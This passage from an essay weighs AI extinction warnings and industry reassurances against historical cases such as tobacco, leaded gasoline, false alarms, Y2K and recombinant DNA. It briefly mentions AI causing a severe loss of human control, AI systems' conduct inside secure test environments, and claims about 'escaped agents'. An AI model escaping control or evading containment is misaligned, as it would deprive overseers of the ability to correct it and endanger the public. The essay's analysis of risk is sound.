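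Researchers also answered Fisher's other points. He admitted that genes could not explain the large rise in lung cancer, but said smoking couldn't either, because the disease was rising faster among men while smoking was rising faster among women. He overlooked the decades between a person's first cigarettes and a tumor. Men had taken up cigarettes earlier, and by 1987 lung cancer was killing more American women than breast cancer was. Later and larger studies mostly found more lung cancer, not less, among people who inhaled deeply.

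Fisher was partly right. In 2008 geneticists identified a common variant on chromosome 15 that is linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer, though each copy raises the risk of cancer by only about 30%. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues tested his theory on pairs of identical Nordic twins in which one had smoked and the other never had. The smokers were about five times as likely to get lung cancer, and genes can't explain that difference because identical twins share them.

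None of these answers relied on Fisher's fee. An unpaid non-smoker who made the same argument would have been equally wrong. If the fee had been enough to refute him, he would have been refuted in 1957, before anyone had made Cornfield's calculation, and even if the gene had turned out to exist.

The payment does matter to someone who had only Fisher's word to go on, much as the funding of the cancer-drug studies matters to a reader who can't check their methods. But money may not have been Fisher's motive. In *When Genius Errs*, the epidemiologist Paul Stolley mentions Fisher's consulting and smoking as possible influences, but mainly criticizes him for being unwilling to examine all of the data. A passage quoted in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) adds that Fisher had just retired, was at loose ends, received a lot of attention for his views, and had long believed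 that medical researchers neglected genetics.

Fisher in turn questioned how his opponents persuaded the public. He called the public warnings about cigarettes "terrifying propaganda" and wrote that the real peril of modern times was the deliberate creation of alarm, not "the mild and soothing weed." Some of the warnings may have been alarmist, but neither their tone nor Fisher's consulting fee had any effect on what smoking did to the lungs.

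### Which AI statements resemble tobacco's

Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have reversed tobacco's strategy by stressing future danger instead of denying present harm, but he notes that social media companies still use the old one. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media is addictive by design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also build AI, so one company can ask for more research on a product it already sells while others in the AI industry warn about a product that doesn't exist yet.

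The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest sees no reversal. In *We've been here before!* (2026), she argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public to sell their products, as tobacco and oil companies did, and that they fund researchers and institutes whose conflicts of interest often go unmentioned. She is right that funding can shape a field without anyone lying, and Little's committee is a good example. But funding doesn't prove that a particular statement is false or that the speaker knows it is, and proving that about the tobacco companies took a lawsuit and their private papers.

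Similar papers may emerge about chatbots. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Florida has sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled a case, and that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. If an AI company tells parents that nobody has proved its chatbot harms children when its own researchers have found that it does, it will be doing what the tobacco companies did. If its researchers have not found harm, the company may be right that the evidence is thin.

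Reassurances about extinction resemble the Frank Statement mostly in their wording. When Jensen Huang calls Hinton's estimate "not grounded on science," he is saying, correctly, that the danger is unproven. The cigarette companies' version of that claim became indefensible because dozens of studies contradicted it, whereas there are no past cases of extinction by superintelligent machines to study. No one has produced a file in which Huang or LeCun privately admits to being afraid. The cigarette companies also went from "no proof" to "not injurious," and a chip maker who concludes that AI is safe because extinction is unproven repeats their mistake.

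If Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in public than they are in private, their behavior is much closer to the tobacco pattern. The hype argument implies the opposite, that executives are calm in private and sound frightened in public. The companies' internal records could show which is right, but few are public. Alexander cites the 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. At the time, Amodei had no AI company and did not work in technology. Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI in which an adviser Amodei had hired discussed how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race between AI developers. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

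These records suggest that Amodei had this fear before he had a financial interest in it, and that at least one of his colleagues had other priorities. But they are a tiny sample, and Alexander chose them to support his side. Kessler, by contrast, had almost 14,000 exhibits, and both parties could introduce them.

Without the cigarette companies and the scientists they paid, there would have been much less reassurance about smoking, although a few independent skeptics would have remained. By contrast, most of the warnings about AI would remain if a listener ignored everyone with a stake in the AI industry. Alexander reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of whom he describes as academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 10% or more. Their opinions could still be wrong, but a sales strategy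 at Anthropic would not explain them.

If Philip Morris had announced in 1954 that its cigarettes might kill people, the admission would have hurt its business, and no one would have taken it as a sign that cigarettes were safe. One manufacturer, Liggett, did admit in the 1990s that smoking causes cancer, and Kessler counted this among her reasons for finding that it had left the conspiracy. But the public learned almost nothing about smoking from Liggett's admission that the Surgeon General hadn't already said in 1964.

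An AI company's warning is weaker evidence than a cigarette company's would have been, because danger has never helped sell cigarettes but, as Serazio argues, it may help sell AI. A company that calls AI dangerous and presents itself as the careful developer is more like a manufacturer of light cigarettes. Manufacturers sold light brands to people who were already worried about their health, but these brands did not make smoking meaningfully safer. Anthropic's critics make a similar accusation when they say its reputation for safety helps it sell the technology it warns about. They may be right, and its safety measures deserve the scrutiny that light cigarettes should have had, but the smokers who switched to light cigarettes were still right to fear smoking.

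## What past reassurances and false alarms show together

People who fear AI can point to false reassurances such as Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and the tobacco companies' Frank Statement, while people who don't fear it can point to famines, epidemics and computer failures that experts predicted but that never happened. Both sides have the history roughly right, but neither can use it to work out how often reassurances or warnings fail, because most of these cases are famous for how they turned out.

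Suppose experts assure the public 1,000 times that something is safe, and they are wrong 20 times. All 20 errors become famous because people get hurt. Only 5 of the 980 correct assurances become famous, because hardly anyone remembers an engineer who said a bridge would hold if it then held. Someone who looks only at the famous cases will find that experts were wrong in 20 out of 25, or 80%, when the true figure is 2%.

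Famous false alarms are just as unrepresentative. When a warning comes true, people often forget that anyone gave it. Most people know that asbestos is dangerous, but few could name anyone who said so early. People retell the story of an expensive false alarm for decades but forget most of the small ones within a year. The choice of cases also depends on who collects them, since a historian of pollution looks for warnings that governments ignored, and a critic of regulation looks for panics.

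### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) shows how the choice of cases can determine a study's conclusion in advance. Its 14 case studies range from asbestos to overfishing, and according to its preface, misplaced "certainty" about the absence of harm delayed action in most of them. But the editors had chosen cases in which action came late. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but judged none suitable. A reviewer, Maynard, agreed that regulators should have paid more attention to some of the early warnings but thought other cases were less clear.

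For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume, two environmental health researchers went looking for the missing false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gathered 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, most of them from a handful of books. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The chapter's list of cases divides as follows:

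| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease. The swine flu case is the most instructive because the experts agreed. After a new flu strain killed a soldier in New Jersey, President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had the injection, no epidemic came, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. Hansen and Tickner still think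 the decision was defensible given what scientists knew. One official adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have done much less harm if the forecast was wrong.

The count of only four false alarms among 88 cases depends largely on how a false alarm is defined. A baseless scare could lead hundreds of thousands of parents to refuse a vaccine and still not count, because no government banned the vaccine. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, made this complaint in an article for Cambridge Network and also charged that the whole volume was political. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain cases were groundless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the list. The true number must be lower, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. But later evidence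 has made some of the uncertain cases look more like false alarms. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization, for example, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

An earlier version of the count appeared in a journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that its criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Acid rain is also hard to classify. A US government program found that it had damaged some highly sensitive mountain forests but that most forests were not known to have suffered. Whether the alarm was true depends on whether it was about some forests or forests in general.

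Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that another researcher might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that false alarms are scarce partly because industries deliberately spread claims of overregulation. Some industries certainly have, but a company's publicity campaign isn't evidence about whether saccharin causes cancer. The chapter's larger conclusion, that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, does not follow from the 88 cases. Comparing the two would require starting from a single list of warnings and checking how each turned out.

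The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to doing that in a book described in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article in Resources, the magazine of the book's publisher. He took 31 controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had listed by 1977, and judged the warnings with a generation of hindsight. By his count, 18 were valid and 13 were not.

Mazur also looked for features that separated the true warnings from the false alarms. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution proved true more often than warnings from government agents or campaigners. Hyped warnings, which sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicize, were no more or less likely to be true than the rest. This is evidence against treating hype as a sign that a warning is false. With only 31 cases, Mazur could easily have missed a moderate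 difference, and none of the cases was about human extinction, but he at least tested directly a claim that people usually just assert.

### Kehoe, Ehrlich and the colliders

A count says how many warnings were true. Individual cases can show what listeners had to go on at the time.

| Case | What people said | What happened | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Robert Kehoe: no danger to the public | Lead was harming people, especially children | Little, while industry paid for most of the research |
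| Famine | Paul Ehrlich: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Far fewer did | His assumption about harvests |
| Particle colliders | Physicists: they can't destroy the Earth | They have not | A published argument from cosmic rays |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists: some experiments could create dangerous microbes | No known outbreak, after safeguards | Laboratory tests |
| Year 2000 problem | Engineers: many computers will fail | Few serious failures, after repairs | The faulty programs themselves |

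General Motors began selling gasoline with a lead additive in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. At least 13 workers in the plants that made the additive soon died, some in straitjackets. The company hired Kehoe, a young pathologist, to investigate, and he became the industry's spokesman, as Needleman (1998) describes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the likely health effects at a government hearing in 1925. Kehoe held that conjecture about harm should not be confused with hard facts, a position that sounds like good science and that Nriagu (1998) traces to that year in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. But for the next 50 years industry paid for nearly all the research that could have supplied those facts, and most of the money went to Kehoe.

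Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican villagers, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the body. But both comparison groups had also been exposed to lead, since the workers shared a plant with the additive and the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead.

In 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level that causes obvious poisoning. Kehoe said he doubted many people were as certain as he was, and added that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive," which may well have been true.

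A week later Muskie's committee heard from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had come across lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. Kehoe had told a journal editor that Patterson was woefully ignorant of biology, and had recommended publishing his paper to expose its faults. But Patterson's measurements from Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies indicated that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Kehoe had also claimed that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen. Patterson replied that a figure from another monitoring network, on the back of the page Kehoe had quoted from, showed a rise.

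Needleman openly sides with Patterson, but a senator with no training in chemistry could turn over the page. Kovarik (2005) notes in *ETHYL* that about 90% of US gasoline contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, made the opposite mistake. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." Famines killed millions in that decade, but nothing like hundreds of millions, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did then. He had good figures for population growth but misjudged how quickly harvests could grow. That was a question for crop scientists, and new varieties of wheat were already spreading through India and Pakistan when the book came out. His defenders can't say that the world escaped because it listened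 to him, since he had written that no emergency program could prevent the famines.

The physicists who dismissed fears about particle colliders had plenty of reason to want their machines switched on. Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 a safety group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years without destroying them. Many of those rays have more energy than the collider can produce.

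Critics of the argument pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

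The possibility of a hidden error limits even an argument this good, as the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a hidden error, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand. The total chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Only more checking by independent experts can lower that total, and they can check the argument only if it is public.

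### When a heeded warning looks like a false one

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on safeguards. The US government issued strict rules in 1976, and no epidemic followed.

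The year 2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked like 1900. Companies and governments spent about $300 billion on repairs, and January 1, 2000 passed quietly in most places. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, an article about the European agency's first volume, mentions the episode as a possible false alarm for future study. The episode is not among the 88 cases.

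The absence of harm is only weak evidence that a danger wasn't real if people took effective precautions. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and that a real danger would cause harm 90% of the time if people ignored it. If they ignore it and nothing happens, his estimate should fall to about 9%. But if they take precautions that prevent the harm 95% of the time, a real danger would cause harm only 4.5% of the time, so his estimate should fall only to about 49% when nothing happens.

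Looking at places that took few precautions can help show whether the precautions were needed. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States about the year 2000 problem, and they also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Both points are fair, but the comparison still suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

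Another way is to examine the faults that the precautions removed. When programmers set the clock forward on copies of unrepaired systems, many failed. One system that the repairs missed, at a hospital in Sheffield, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. So the fault was real, though the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated.

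The best evidence about the danger of recombinant DNA came after US officials began loosening the rules considerably in the late 1970s. They did so after government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Laboratories have since done enormous numbers of recombinant DNA experiments under light precautions without a known outbreak, so the danger from ordinary experiments was probably small all along. Berg and his colleagues couldn't have known that in 1974, and the pause gave people time to find out.

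The same ambiguity could arise with AI. If governments impose strict limits and no catastrophe follows, one side will say that the limits worked and the other that the warnings were hype. To judge between them, people would need to know what AI systems tried to do inside secure test environments, or what happened in countries without limits. Relying on the second kind of evidence would be dangerous, since an AI catastrophe might spread beyond the country where it began.

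### Which past cases resemble AI?

Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so his reassurances belong with other industries' assurances about their own products. Hinton's warning belongs with other predictions of the end of the world. Both comparisons are accurate, but they lead to opposite conclusions about AI.

A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes the conflict visible. To estimate the chance that the next case in a class will have some outcome, add one to the number of past cases that had it and two to the total. If there have been 100 predictions of the end of the world and all have failed, the chance that the next is right is

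1 ÷ 102 ≈ 1%

For the other class, Mazur's 31 controversies are a rough substitute, since many of them involved a company with a product to defend. The warning was valid in 18, so the chance that the next warning is valid is

19 ÷ 33 ≈ 58%

Someone who can't decide between the two classes might average them and get about 30%, but that number would depend entirely on which classes he happened to think of.

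To justify preferring one reference class over another, a person has to show that whatever produced the past results is also at work in the present case. Most failed predictions of the end of the world came from scripture, astrology or calendars. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844. These failures are strong evidence against those methods but little evidence against a forecast that uses a different one. A critic could make the class relevant by showing that people believe in AI catastrophe for the same reasons that people believed Miller, and that the technical arguments came afterward. The record is also skewed because a correct prediction of human extinction would have left no one to look back on it, so every such prediction that people can look back on has failed.

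The class of industries has a different weakness. When Mazur called a warning valid, he meant that a technology really did threaten health. At most, then, the 58% is a reason to expect that AI will harm some people, which hardly anyone disputes, and not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The shared cause is also only partly present. Huang has sales to protect, as Kehoe did, but Kehoe also controlled the evidence of harm to people who were already breathing the lead. Nobody has comparable data on harm from superintelligence, because it doesn't exist.

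In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that people can't learn about rare catastrophes from experience, and that this, more than uncertainty, is the best reason to take precautions. If he is right, no class of past events can provide a trustworthy probability of extinction from AI. Past events can still help expose a bad argument. Someone who cites only failed prophets, or only manufacturers who lied, should have a reason for choosing those cases that doesn't depend on the conclusion they support.

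Kehoe's long experience was a poor substitute for data that other people could examine, and Ehrlich's confidence had no effect on harvests. Five chosen cases can't prove that open arguments are usually right, and Ehrlich's was wrong even though he published it as a book. But publication allowed crop scientists to find its weak assumption. It also allowed critics to find the gap in the physicists' first argument, and Giddings and Mangano to close it.

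These histories justify giving less weight to unsupported assurances and warnings, whoever makes them, and more to claims whose reasoning other people can test. By that standard, Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate and Huang's dismissal of it both deserve little weight. Bengio's and LeCun's claims about the escaped agents deserve more, because engineers can test them.
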